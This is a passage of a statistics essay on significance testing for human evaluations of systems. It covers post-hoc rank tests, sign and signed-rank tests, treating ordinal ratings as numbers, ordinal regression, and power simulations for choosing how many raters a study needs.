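The tests disagree because the mean ranks also depend on where the raters put B. Four raters put B between A and C, so A is two places ahead of C in their rankings, and the Nemenyi test gives these rankings twice the weight of the five in which A is one place ahead. The sign test counts all nine equally. A two-place gap may reflect a stronger preference for A over C, or only that B is of middling quality. The sign test also has few possible p-values. With ten raters, the only result more extreme than nine to one is ten to zero, whose p-value is 0.002, so no result falls just below Holm's threshold of 0.0167.

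The normal approximation behind the critical difference has little effect on the result for A and C. If the three systems are interchangeable, a rater puts A one place above C with probability 1/3 and two places above with probability 1/6, and likewise for C above A. Over ten raters, these probabilities give an exact p-value of 0.0081 for a gap at least as large as the one between A and C, compared with 0.0073 from the normal approximation. Multiplying the exact value by three to correct for the three pairwise comparisons gives only 0.024.

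The normal approximation is less accurate for very small p-values. If five raters all put A first and C last, the exact p-value is 0.00026, while the normal approximation gives 0.0016. This matters most with many systems and few raters, because correcting for many pairs requires very small p-values. With 25 systems and five raters, two rank sums must differ by at least 88 to be significant under the normal approximation with a Bonferroni correction, but by only 83 under the exact calculation. With eleven systems and four raters, the required difference is 32 under the normal approximation, 31 under the Nemenyi test and 30 under the exact calculation. When raters greatly outnumber systems, the Nemenyi threshold tends to be slightly too low. A computer can calculate exact values in less than a second for studies of ordinary size, so there is little reason to use the approximations.

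Researchers still use the Nemenyi test for large comparisons. *PoolBench* (2026), for example, applied it to all 171 pairs of 19 methods for extracting concepts from language models and found significant differences in 77 of them.

### How other systems change the verdict

Suppose the team adds a system D, and all ten raters rank it last. Their rankings of A, B and C relative to each other don't change, so the mean ranks of A and C are still 1.2 apart. But with four systems, the critical difference rises to 1.48, so the Nemenyi test no longer finds a difference between A and C, even though the overall Friedman statistic rises from 7.2 to 22.3. The formula for the critical difference assumes that any system could take any of the four places, but D always comes last, so the ranks of A and C vary less than the formula assumes.

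Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2016), in *Should We Really Use Post-Hoc Tests Based on Mean-Ranks?*, argue that researchers should stop using mean-rank post-hoc tests because the result for two systems should not depend on which others took part. In a simulation with 20 data sets, they compared two algorithms whose average performance differed by 1.5 standard deviations, alongside three much better ones. The sign test detected the difference 94% of the time and the mean-rank test less than 5% of the time.

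Adding other systems can also create a significant difference between two systems. In another of their examples, A and B each win on ten of 20 data sets, so a direct comparison gives a p-value of 1. The comparison then adds three more algorithms, two of which beat A on every data set but beat B only on the ten where B does badly. The mean ranks of A and B are now 1.5 apart, which exceeds the critical difference of 1.4. A team could cause this by entering several weaker versions of its own system. When a rater prefers the team's best system to a rival, the weaker versions may also rank above the rival and push it several places down. When the rater prefers the rival, the team's best system still ranks directly below it.

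In real data too, whether two systems differ significantly can depend on which other systems are included in the test. Benavoli and colleagues compared seven classifiers on 54 data sets. They tested the difference between naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes alongside each possible pair of the other five classifiers, and it was significant with seven of the ten pairs.

They recommend the sign test or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also uses the sizes of the differences, followed by a correction for the number of pairs. In the example with D, the sign test for A and C still gives a p-value of 0.021. All ten raters prefer A, B and C to D, so those three comparisons each have a p-value of 0.002, which is below Holm's first three thresholds. The comparison of A and C is then tested against 0.0167, the same threshold as before. A Bonferroni correction for six pairs would have lowered that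 threshold to 0.0083.

Even with Holm's correction, whether two systems differ significantly can still depend on which other systems are tested. Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, combined four classifiers with every possible set of four others from a pool of 19. They ran signed-rank tests with Holm's correction on each of the 3,876 combinations and found four different patterns of significant differences among the original four classifiers. The original classifiers' results and the p-value for each pair stayed the same, but the threshold for each pair depended on the other pairs.

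Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues conclude that researchers should drop the correction and publish a table of each pair's wins, ties and losses, average difference and uncorrected p-value. They point out that a team can hide a new system's weakness by adding systems until no difference is significant, and argue that a consistent correction would have to count every version the team tried and discarded. These are good reasons to publish the uncorrected p-values. But if the systems are equal, a table of 66 pairs will still contain about three p-values below 0.05 by chance, so it seems best to report both the corrected and uncorrected p-values, along with the number of comparisons.

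Benavoli and colleagues want to replace p-values with Bayesian methods, which estimate how probable it is that one system is better. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues show such an analysis for two classifiers, ROCKET and InceptionTime, on 108 data sets. The signed-rank test gives a p-value of 0.15. The Bayesian analysis gives a 77.7% probability that ROCKET is better by a meaningful margin and a 17.3% probability that there is no meaningful difference. These probabilities are closer to what most readers want to know, but the researcher has to decide how large a difference is meaningful, which is hard when the data are only ranks.

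### Is the signed-rank test suitable for ratings?

To carry out the signed-rank test on ratings, a researcher subtracts each rater's score for one system from their score for the other, ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. If the systems are equally good, the two sums should be similar. The test doesn't require normally distributed data, but it assumes that the differences are symmetrically distributed.

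*Evaluating gesture generation in a large-scale open challenge* (Kucherenko, Wolfert and colleagues, 2023) applies this test to human ratings from the GENEA Challenge 2022, which compared systems that generate gestures for a speaking virtual character. Raters watched eight silent videos per page and scored how human-like the movement looked, from 0 to 100. The organisers compared each pair of conditions (the systems, plus recordings of real people) using ratings from pages where both appeared, which gave at least 603 pairs of ratings per test. After Holm's correction, 40 of 45 pairs of conditions differed significantly in the full-body study and 53 of 55 in the upper-body study. Kucherenko and colleagues call this analysis valid for ordinal scales.

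In *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, Syiem and Velloso (2026) argue against using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test on strictly ordinal data. The test subtracts scores before ranking the differences, but the size of a difference has no meaning on a strictly ordinal scale. It was still the most common follow-up to the Friedman test in the studies they surveyed.

The result of a signed-rank test can depend on which numbers label the rating categories. In an invented example, eight raters score two systems, A and C, from 1 to 5. Six give A a 5 and C a 4, and the other two give A a 1 and C a 3. The signed-rank test ranks the two differences in C's favour as the largest, and its exact p-value is 0.80. If the top category is labelled 7 instead of 5, the order of the categories stays the same, but the six differences in A's favour become the largest and the p-value falls to 0.03. The sign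 test gives 0.29 in both cases.

Syiem and Velloso's objection is therefore correct for ratings with a few categories. A slider from 0 to 100 may come closer to measuring distances, but the GENEA raters also saw labels from "Bad" to "Excellent", and they may not have seen the steps between those labels as equal.

In *The rank difference test*, Kornbrot (1990) proposed a modified signed-rank test for ordinal data. According to RDocumentation's *rdt*, the manual page for a software version, the researcher ranks all the scores for both systems together, then performs the signed-rank test on those ranks. Changing the labels then has no effect, and in the example the p-value is 0.03 with either set of labels. But ranking all raters' scores together assumes that one rater's 4 means the same as another's. The Friedman test avoids this assumption by ranking within each rater.

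The signed-rank test uses differences between scores, and full rankings contain no scores. A researcher could subtract ranks instead. For A and C in the ten-rater example, that gives an exact p-value of 0.014, below Holm's threshold. But the result depends on how many raters ranked B between A and C, so Benavoli and colleagues' objection to mean ranks applies here too, and the sign test is the safer choice for full rankings.

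The GENEA analysis also involves pseudo-replication. The full-body study had 121 raters, so a test with 615 pairs used about five from each rater. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) describes the same problem with overlapping samples of test tasks, where dependence between pairs makes signed-rank p-values too small and reporting effect sizes doesn't correct them. The largest GENEA differences would probably remain significant under a stricter analysis, since full-body median scores ranged from 27.5 to 71, but results close to the significance threshold are less certain.

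### The smallest possible p-value

With a small panel, even a unanimous preference may not be significant. If all $n$ raters prefer A to C, the two-sided sign test gives $p = 2/2^n$. For five raters that is 0.0625, so a panel of five can never reach the 0.05 level. Demšar's table of critical values, which relies on an approximation, wrongly lists five wins out of five as significant. The signed-rank test has the same limit, so GraphPad, a statistics software company, describes it as having zero power with five or fewer pairs.

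Corrections raise the minimum number of raters. The table shows how many the sign test needs to find even one significant difference when a study compares every pair and uses Holm's or Bonferroni's correction:

| Systems | Pairs | Threshold for the smallest p-value | Raters needed if all agree | Raters needed if one disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.0167 | 7 | 11 |
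| 4 | 6 | 0.0083 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.005 | 9 | 13 |
| 12 | 66 | 0.00076 | 12 | 16 |

These are the smallest panels that could produce a significant result, but they don't make one likely. With seven raters and three systems, a single dissenting vote prevents a significant result.

Tests on mean ranks can reach significance with fewer raters than the sign test. If three raters all put A first, B second and C last, the exact p-value for A and C is 0.009, or 0.028 after correction for three pairs. The corrected value equals the p-value of the overall Friedman test, because three raters can produce so large a gap only by giving identical rankings. The result is therefore evidence that the three systems are not interchangeable. The comparison of A and C alone rests on three votes, for which the sign test gives a p-value of 0.25.

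The ten raters who ranked twelve systems for *PixelBench* would also be too few for the sign test with raters as blocks. Even if all ten preferred the same system in a pair, the p-value would be 0.002, or 0.13 after correction for 66 pairs. If the researchers had planned to compare only one system with the other eleven, a unanimous preference would have been significant, because the threshold would have been 0.0045.

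## How ratings are distributed and what it costs to treat them as numbers

Many researchers treat ratings as ordinary numbers and compare the averages with a t-test or ANOVA instead of using sign tests or rank tests. Critics object that ratings are not normally distributed and that the steps between them may be unequal. Using more raters largely solves the normality problem but does not address unequal steps.

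### Why ratings are rarely normal

A rating scale has few categories, and ratings often cluster in one of them. Syiem and Velloso reprint ratings from a study by Fitton and colleagues, in which 102 people scored the usefulness of a virtual reality training session from 1 to 5. Of these, 53 gave the top rating and one gave the lowest. Statisticians call clustering at the top a ceiling effect and clustering at the bottom a floor effect. A ceiling effect skews the distribution because ratings can fall far below the top category but can't rise above it.

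The same people can produce differently shaped distributions for different questions. In *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (Thompson, Waller and colleagues, 2026), 216 people, most of them deaf or hard of hearing, gave 4,832 ratings of television captions on a scale from 1 to 7. When they judged caption quality, neither end of the scale received more than 21% of the ratings in any condition. Skewness, which is zero for a symmetrical distribution and negative for one with a long tail of low values, ranged from −0.61 to 0.17. When they judged how much they had understood, up to 37% chose the top rating and skewness reached −1.18.

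The ends of the scale also limit how much ratings can vary. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings with mean $m$ have a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{(m-1)(5-m)}$, which is 2.0 for a mean of 3 but only 0.62 for a mean of 4.9. *Under my umbrella*, an article on rating scales, concludes that these limits make standard ANOVA's assumption of equal variances between conditions less plausible. In Thompson and colleagues' data, the standard deviation was 1.86 in the condition with a mean of 3.66 and 1.41 in the one with a mean of 5.20.

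Opposing tastes can split the ratings into two peaks. Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, invent 100 Marines and 100 college students who report how often they feel sad:

| Group | Never | Rarely | Sometimes | Often | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marines | 40 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Students | 5 | 12 | 19 | 44 | 20 |

When their answers are scored from 1 to 5, the Marines average 2.75 and the students 3.62. A t-test and a rank test both indicate that the students are sad more often, yet more Marines than students are always sad. Ratings of an image style that some raters love and others hate would show the same pattern.

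Raters use the scale differently. If one never goes below 4 and another never goes above 3, their pooled scores have two peaks even if they agree completely about which outputs are better. Subtracting each rater's mean removes the difference in generosity but not differences in range, so a rater who uses the whole scale still influences the averages more than one who uses only 3 and 4.

Full rankings can't be normally distributed. If raters rank four systems without ties, each rank from 1 to 4 makes up exactly a quarter of the data. A histogram of all the ranks is therefore flat whatever the raters prefer, so testing it for normality reveals nothing about the systems.

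### What ANOVA requires

When every rater scores every system, ANOVA describes each rating as a sum:

$$\text{rating} = \text{overall mean} + \text{rater effect} + \text{system effect} + \text{error}.$$

It assumes that the errors are normal, not the raw ratings. If one system's ratings form a bell curve around 2 and another's form one around 4, the combined ratings have two peaks, but the errors can still be normal.

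Even the errors need not be exactly normal. Narwaria, Krasula and Le Callet, in *Data Analysis in Multimedia Quality Assessment*, point out that a t-test or ANOVA compares a test statistic with a known distribution, so the test depends on whether the statistic follows that distribution. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent ratings is approximately normal whatever the distribution of the individual ratings. The skewness of an average of $n$ ratings is the skewness of a single rating divided by $\sqrt{n}$. With 20 independent raters, the average for the most skewed captioning condition would have a skewness of only −0.26.

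Having the same raters score both systems also helps. If systems A and B are interchangeable, a rater is as likely to score A two points above B as two points below, so the differences are symmetrically distributed even if the ratings are highly skewed.

The theorem doesn't specify how many raters are enough. Narwaria and colleagues cite recommendations of at least 15 or 24 participants for tests of audio and video quality. Adding raters can't recover preferences hidden by a ceiling or make the steps of the scale equal. Averaging can also conceal disagreement, since an average of 3 may come from raters who all chose 3 or from equal numbers who chose 1 and 5.

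A common procedure is to test the ratings for normality, then use ANOVA if they pass and a non-parametric test if they fail. This is a weak way to choose, partly because the outcome depends so much on the sample size. The Jarque–Bera test, for example, uses the statistic

$$\frac{n}{6}\left(S^2+\frac{(K-3)^2}{4}\right),$$

where $S$ is the skewness and $K$ is the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, which is 3 for a normal distribution. Suppose the skewness is −0.61 and the kurtosis is 3. The statistic is 1.2 for 20 ratings and 6.2 for 100, and the 5% threshold is 5.99. The procedure would therefore allow ANOVA for the smaller sample, where the central limit theorem helps less, and forbid it for the larger one.

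Narwaria and colleagues also argue that choosing the test this way raises the rate of false positives, because the two tests reject the null hypothesis for different datasets. The rate won't necessarily rise, since each dataset undergoes only one of the tests, but the procedure no longer guarantees a rate of 5%. Running both tests and reporting the smaller p-value will push the rate above 5%. Narwaria and colleagues recommend first asking whether the mean is a useful summary. Researchers can decide this before they collect any data, and they can't determine it from a normality test.

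### Dependence in listening tests

Audio researchers have examined whether ANOVA's assumptions hold for scores from MUSHRA (multi-stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor), a listening test also common in research on synthetic speech. The International Telecommunication Union describes the test in *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015). Listeners hear several versions of an excerpt about ten seconds long and score each from 0 to 100. The versions include the unprocessed original (the hidden reference) and at least two deliberately degraded recordings (the anchors).

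The test's rules help make the scores non-normal. Researchers exclude any listener who scores the hidden reference below 90 on more than 15% of the excerpts. The remaining listeners nearly always score the reference between 90 and 100, so its scores vary little, while those of a mediocre system can vary widely. For the test as a whole, the ITU considers scores between 20 and 80 ideal and warns that the results may be invalid if most conditions score above 80.

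Mendonça and Delikaris-Manias (2018), in *Statistical Tests with MUSHRA Data*, used data from one experiment and one questionnaire to check four assumptions of ANOVA: equal steps between scores, normality, equal variances and independence. They found that MUSHRA data tend to violate all four and considered the lack of independence the most serious violation. They concluded that ANOVA is likely to give false positives and that researchers should never use it for MUSHRA. They recommended the Friedman test, the Wilcoxon test or resampling instead. Resampling estimates chance variation by repeatedly redrawing or reshuffling the data.

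The format makes the score for one version depend on the others, because a listener who scores several versions is also ranking them and comparing them in pairs (*Statistics of MUSHRA Revisited*, 2009). Scores can also be dependent because each listener scores many excerpts. Suppose 20 listeners each score two systems on ten excerpts, giving 200 differences between the systems. If any two differences from the same listener have a correlation of 0.3, the 200 differences contain as much information as $200/(1+9\times0.3)$, or about 54, independent ones. A t-test that treats all 200 as independent would reject a true null hypothesis about 31% of the time instead of 5%.

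The Friedman test accounts for the dependence between scores within a row, but treating 200 rows from 20 listeners as independent would still be pseudo-replication. Averaging each listener's scores over the excerpts solves that problem, both for the Friedman test and for an ANOVA with a rater effect. Unequal steps on the rating scale are therefore a better reason than dependence to prefer the Friedman test, and they are also a reason against using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

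### Can averages put systems in the wrong order?

*Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) surveyed every article that mentioned "Likert" in three psychology journals. All the articles that analysed ordinal data treated the data as numbers. The paper shows that this can produce false positives, hide real differences and even reverse the order of two groups.

To explain how, they assume that each rating comes from a latent opinion, which lies on a continuous scale that researchers can't observe. Suppose opinions about each system are normally distributed and raters choose the nearest whole number from 1 to 5. Any opinion above 4.5 becomes a 5, however far above it lies. For four invented systems, this gives:

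| System | Mean opinion | Standard deviation of opinions | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.00 | 0.5 | 4.00 |
| B | 4.00 | 2.0 | 3.67 |
| C | 4.30 | 2.0 | 3.85 |
| D | 4.56 | 2.0 | 4.00 |

Compared with A, B has the same mean opinion but a lower average rating, C has a higher mean opinion but a lower average rating, and D has a much higher mean opinion but the same average rating. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* uses a graph to trace all three errors to differences in spread. People disagree more about B, C and D than about A, and the top of the scale cuts off the highest opinions of them but not most of the low ones.

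Converting ratings to ranks reduces the problem in this example. If opinions about A and C are independent, 42% of raters rate C higher, 35% rate A higher, and the rest rate them equally. The ranks therefore favour C, in line with the mean opinions. They also slightly favour A over B, by 40% to 37%, although the mean opinions of those two are equal. This is because some raters who prefer B give both systems a 5, which hides their preference. If raters had ranked the outputs directly, the split would have been even.

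Other researchers defend parametric tests. In *Crowd-sourcing NLG Data*, Novikova, Lemon and Rieser (2016) used mainly parametric methods to analyse people's ratings of short restaurant descriptions on six-point scales. They quote Carifio and Perla, who consider such methods "perfectly appropriate" for Likert scales, and Norman, who wrote that researchers can use them "with no fear of coming to the wrong conclusion". Norman relies on studies going back to the 1930s that found parametric tests robust when their assumptions fail.

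Much of the defence of treating ratings as numbers concerns the sum or average of answers to several related questions. Syiem and Velloso report that researchers largely agree that it is wrong to treat answers to a single question as numbers. A preference study often asks only one question, such as how good an output is overall. Even with several questions, averaging may not help, since Liddell and Kruschke find that it doesn't reduce the errors they describe.

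The two sides are partly answering different questions. Robustness studies typically test whether a method keeps its false-positive rate near 5% when the groups don't differ. With independent raters and a reasonable sample, t-tests usually do. In the comparison of A and B, the average ratings do differ, and the t-test correctly detects this. But the result is misleading about the opinions behind the ratings, and adding raters only makes it more significant. Williams explains in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* that the psychologist S. S. Stevens's well-known rules about which statistics suit which data arose from concerns about measurement. A test of normality doesn't address those concerns.

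Whether comparing average ratings is enough depends on the purpose of the study. It is enough for a company that wants to predict its product's average star rating, but a researcher who wants to know which system people like more has to make an assumption about how ratings relate to liking.

Liddell and Kruschke's solution needs such an assumption too. C has a higher mean opinion than A only on the chosen latent scale. If the difference between a bad output and a terrible one counted for more, C's mean could fall below A's. Schnuerch and colleagues therefore recommend first checking for stochastic dominance, which means that one system's share of ratings at or above every point on the scale is at least as large as the other's. If this holds, the means have the same order on any latent scale. A and C fail the check, because almost everyone gives A a 3 or better, compared with 82% for C, but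 46% give C a 5, compared with 16% for A. Reporting that A is safer and C more divisive is more informative than comparing their means.

Real data are often less extreme. Thompson and colleagues fitted three models to their caption ratings, treating the ratings first as numbers and then as ordered categories. For 12 of the 13 effects they tested, the conclusion about significance at the 5% level was the same both ways. In both analyses, for example, delay lowered quality ratings, and it lowered them more for broadcasters' captions, which lagged by 7 to 12 seconds, than for automatic captions with a two-second delay. Thompson and colleagues attribute the similar results to the modest skew and the small share of ratings at the ends of the scale.

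The exception was a three-way interaction, which tested whether the combined effect of caption source and delay depended on the viewer's hearing. Its p-value was 0.056 with ratings treated as numbers and 0.018 with ratings treated as categories. Interactions are especially sensitive to the scale because they compare the sizes of differences. Suppose opinions have a standard deviation of 1 and raters again choose the nearest whole number. Raising the mean opinion from 3 to 4 adds 0.93 to the average rating, but raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.69. If an improvement raises opinion of a mediocre system and a good one by one point each, it will appear from the average ratings to have helped the mediocre one more.

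### Ordinal regression

Ordinal regression estimates the latent opinions from the ratings without assuming equal steps between ratings. A scale with five ratings has four thresholds, $\tau_1$ to $\tau_4$. A rater gives a 1 if their opinion is below $\tau_1$, a 2 if it is between $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, and so on. The probability of a rating is the area under the distribution of opinions between two thresholds. In an example from Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), the opinions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the thresholds around the second category are −1 and 1. About 84% of opinions lie below 1 and 16% below −1, so about 68% of people choose that category.

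A better system shifts the curve upwards while the thresholds stay in place. For system $s$, the probability of a rating of $c$ or lower is

$$P(\text{rating}\le c)=\Phi(\tau_c-\beta_s),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$, and $\beta_s$ is the system's advantage over a reference system, in standard deviations of opinion. Software estimates the thresholds and the advantages together. This version uses the normal curve and is known as an ordered probit model. An ordered logit model uses the similar logistic curve.

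Syiem and Velloso fitted the model to the ratings of virtual reality training. The reference group learned a task by doing it, and another group watched an avatar that looked only slightly like them. The estimated thresholds were −2.59, −1.88, −1.14 and −0.25, so the range of opinions that leads to a 4 was about a quarter wider than the range that leads to a 2. The avatar group's opinions were 0.49 standard deviations lower, with a p-value of 0.12. These estimates give the following shares, shown next to the actual ones from 26 people in each group:

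| Rating | Doing: model | Doing: actual | Watching: model | Watching: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% |
| 2 | 3% | 4% | 6% | 0% |
| 3 | 10% | 12% | 17% | 15% |
| 4 | 28% | 23% | 34% | 46% |
| 5 | 60% | 62% | 40% | 35% |

The second group's mean opinion, −0.49, lies in the range for a 4, so Syiem and Velloso infer that 4 is the most likely rating. But in their model 5 is more likely, because the range for a 5 has no upper limit. The most common actual rating was 4, so a simple shift of the curve doesn't fully describe this group.

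Each person in that study belonged to only one group. When the same raters judge many outputs, the model needs terms for raters and items:

$$P(\text{rating}\le c)=\Phi(\tau_c-\beta_s-u_i-v_j).$$

Here $u_i$ is the generosity of rater $i$ and $v_j$ is how highly raters tend to score the outputs for item $j$, whichever system made them. Analysts usually treat both as random draws from normal distributions, which makes the model a cumulative link mixed model. A member of the second group who was half a standard deviation more generous than average would have a 60% chance of giving a 5, up from 40%.

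These terms account for generous raters and easy prompts, but not for differences in taste. If some raters prefer system A and others prefer B, the model also needs a system effect that varies between raters. Without it, the analysis still has pseudo-replication. Thompson and colleagues included a term for each viewer and each video but did not let the effect of delay vary between viewers, so their test of delay had about 4,560 degrees of freedom with only 216 participants. The large effect of delay would very probably survive a stricter analysis, but the interaction with a p-value of 0.018 might not.

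The basic model also assumes that opinions are equally spread for every system, so it doesn't fully solve the problem in the comparison of A and B. To allow for different spreads, researchers can estimate a standard deviation $\sigma_s$ for each system and use $\Phi\left((\tau_c-\beta_s)/\sigma_s\right)$. Another assumption, called proportional odds, is that a system's advantage is the same at every threshold. This assumption fails if, for example, a system avoids terrible outputs but rarely produces excellent ones. Researchers can relax it too, but they then have to estimate more quantities from the same ratings.

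### How researchers analyse ordinal data in practice

Syiem and Velloso examined how researchers in human–computer interaction analyse ordinal data. They searched the 2024 papers of CHI, the field's main conference, drew 100 of the 558 results at random and kept 94. These papers contained 257 overall tests:

| Overall test | Number | Assumes equal steps? |
|---|---|---|
| ANOVA family | 71 | Yes |
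| Kruskal–Wallis test (for separate groups of raters) | 70 | No |
| ANOVA after an aligned rank transform | 60 | Yes |
| Friedman test | 56 | No |

The aligned rank transform counts as non-parametric, but it subtracts averages from the scores before ranking them, so it relies on the distances between scores. Syiem and Velloso classified 527 tests, including pairwise comparisons, and found that 319 assumed equal steps between scores. Almost half of those were non-parametric, so researchers who choose a non-parametric test because their data are ordinal may still be assuming equal steps. Only ten analyses used cumulative link models, with or without rater effects.

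Syiem and Velloso recommend ordinal models because these models use the order of the categories without assuming equal steps between them. They also argue that ordinal models have more power than non-parametric tests. Bürkner and Vuorre add that researchers often have to fit an ordinal model to find out whether treating ratings as numbers is harmless, and can then report that model.

Syiem and Velloso's reanalysis is weak evidence that ordinal models have greater power. Fitton and colleagues had used ANOVA and found no differences between the four training groups on any of nine workload questions. The ordinal models gave p-values below 0.05 for two comparisons, one on physical demand (p = 0.019) and one on stress (p = 0.037). But with three comparisons for each of the nine questions, neither result would remain significant after a Bonferroni or Holm correction. The reanalysis compared ordinal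 regression only with ANOVA, not with the Friedman test.

Ordinal regression suits ratings better than full rankings because it doesn't account for the dependence between ranks in the same row, as the Friedman test does. It also has trouble estimating how much raters differ when there are very few of them. Four raters provide only four values of $u_i$ for estimating how much their generosity varies, and the variation in their tastes must be estimated from the same four people.

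## Simulations of how many raters are enough

Four raters are too few to estimate how much tastes vary. The number needed depends on the size of the difference between the systems and on how many judgments each rater makes. Researchers can work it out in advance with a power simulation. They invent a population in which one system is better, simulate the planned study on it thousands of times, and count how often the test detects the difference.

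### One vote per rater

Suppose 60% of people prefer system A to system B, and a team plans to ask 50 people for one vote each. A simulation draws 50 votes, each with a 60% chance of going to A, and runs the sign test on them. If this is repeated 10,000 times, the test shows a significant preference for A in about 2,400 of them, so the power is about 24%.

For this simple design, a formula gives the required number of raters directly. With $n$ raters, A's share of the votes is significantly above one half if it exceeds one half by about $0.98/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1.96 standard deviations of the share expected from coin flips. If the true share is $p$, the observed share varies around $p$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For 80% power, $p$ must lie 0.84 of these standard deviations above the threshold, which gives

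$$n=\left(\frac{0.98+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2.$$

| True preference | Raters needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | about 780 |
| 60 to 40 | 194 |
| 65 to 35 | 85 |
| 70 to 30 | 47 |
| 80 to 20 | 20 |

Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of raters needed. The formula uses a normal approximation, and the exact sign test needs slightly more raters. For a 70 to 30 preference, the exact test has about 78% power with 47 raters, and its power stays above 80% only with 54 or more.

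*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) uses a similar formula for 90% power, in which the required number of votes is about 2.63 divided by the square of the margin $p-0.5$. Lee applied it to Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on the answers of two anonymous chatbots. Of the 34 pairs of chatbots with at least 200 votes (not counting ties), six had votes split no more unevenly than 60 to 40. At the median margin of those six pairs, a study would need 506 votes. Close contests made up 14% of the comparisons in a set of votes on images and 41% in a set of votes on computer code.

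These figures assume that every vote is independent. Lee tested this assumption by allowing votes on the same prompt to be correlated, which made almost no difference. But visitors to Chatbot Arena rarely enter the same prompt twice, so the test could show little. It also did not allow for correlation between votes by the same person.

### Counting the same rater more than once

In the example of ten raters and three systems, $Q$ was 7.2 and Kendall's $W$ was 0.36. Suppose each rater now judges eight items and gives the same ranking every time. An analyst who counts all 80 rankings as independent gets

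$$Q=n(k-1)W=80\times2\times0.36=57.6.$$

The chi-squared p-value falls from 0.027 to about $3 \times 10^{-13}$, although the study still contains the opinions of only ten people. $W$ stays at 0.36 because the raters agree with each other exactly as much as before.

Real raters are less consistent from one item to the next, so their extra judgments do add some information. The design effect measures how much. If each rater makes $m$ judgments, and any two judgments by the same rater have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average is

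$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

times what it would be with independent judgments. Dividing the number of judgments by this factor gives the number of independent judgments they are worth. With eight judgments per rater and $\rho = 0.3$, the factor is 3.1, so the 80 judgments are worth about 26. If the raters repeat themselves exactly, $\rho$ is 1, the factor is 8 and the 80 judgments are worth ten.

Extra judgments from the same people soon add little information. One rater's judgments, however many, are equivalent to at most $1/\rho$ independent ones, or 3.3 when $\rho$ is 0.3. If the ten raters judged 100 items each, their 1,000 judgments would be equivalent to only about 33 independent ones. To match 194 independent votes, a team would need 76 raters with eight votes each, and at least 59 raters even if each voted thousands of times. The correlation here is between a rater's preferences on different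 items, so it reflects lasting tastes rather than a general tendency to give high scores.

### What typical studies can detect

When several raters judge several items, a simulation has to include variation among the raters and among the items. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), Card and colleagues gave each simulated rater a tendency to rate high or low and a personal preference between the two systems. They gave each item similar effects and added random noise to every rating. To choose realistic amounts of variation, they fitted a mixed model to several large public sets of ratings.

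They also examined 86 papers from EMNLP 2019, a conference on language technology, in which people compared systems. Of the 97 experiments in these papers, only 24% reported any significance test, while 63% marked the best result in bold or with a star. Among experiments with rating scales, 57% collected three ratings per item and 69% used 100 items or fewer.

In the simulations, a study with three raters and 100 items reached 80% power only if the systems differed by at least a fifth of the scale, or one full step on a six-point scale. This result assumes the higher of two levels of variation, which was typical of most of the public data. Even at the lower level, the study would usually miss a difference of a twentieth of the scale. Detecting that difference with 100 items took ten or more ratings per item.

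A formula shows why three raters are such a severe limit. Suppose $a$ raters each score both systems on $b$ items. The variance of the measured difference between the systems is

$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{a}+\frac{\sigma_i^2}{b}+\frac{2\sigma_e^2}{ab},$$

where $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_i$ measure how much the difference varies between raters and between items, and $\sigma_e$ is the remaining noise in a single rating. More items reduce the second and third terms but not the first. For 80% power, the true difference must be about 2.8 times the square root of this variance. The table uses invented but plausible values on a scale from 0 to 1, with $\sigma_r = \sigma_i = 0.1$ and $\sigma_e = 0.25$:

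| Raters | Items | Ratings per system | Smallest difference detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 0.06 |

With only three raters, using ten times as many items hardly helps. Spreading 300 ratings over ten people instead of three helps much more. In practice, the figures for three raters would be worse than those in the table, because the analyst also has to estimate $\sigma_r$ from only three people.

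Howcroft and Rieser (2021) argue in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?* that even Card and colleagues were too optimistic. The earlier simulations produced ratings with equal steps and analysed them with a linear model, which treats ratings as ordinary numbers. Howcroft and Rieser instead simulated latent opinions, divided them into six categories with unequal steps, and analysed the same ratings with both a linear and an ordinal mixed model. Each simulated rater also judged only 25 items, so three ratings for each of 100 items from two systems came from 24 people instead of three.

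The ordinal model detected the difference more often than the linear model in every setting. With 50 items, it had about as much power as the linear model with 100. Its advantage was greatest when the ratings varied a lot and the difference was small, which is common in practice. In the real data, nine of 12 differences between systems were smaller than three quarters of the average step between ratings. To detect a difference of that size with 80% power from 100 items and three ratings per item, a study needed the ordinal model unless variation was low.

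This is good evidence that treating ratings as numbers can waste judgments, but the factor of two may not apply elsewhere. Howcroft and Rieser generated their data from the same kind of model that performed best in the comparison. They ran 100 simulated studies per setting, so an estimated power of 80% has a standard error of four percentage points. The smallest difference they list is a quarter of a step, and with no setting in which the systems are equal, the comparison can't show whether the ordinal model also produces more false positives.

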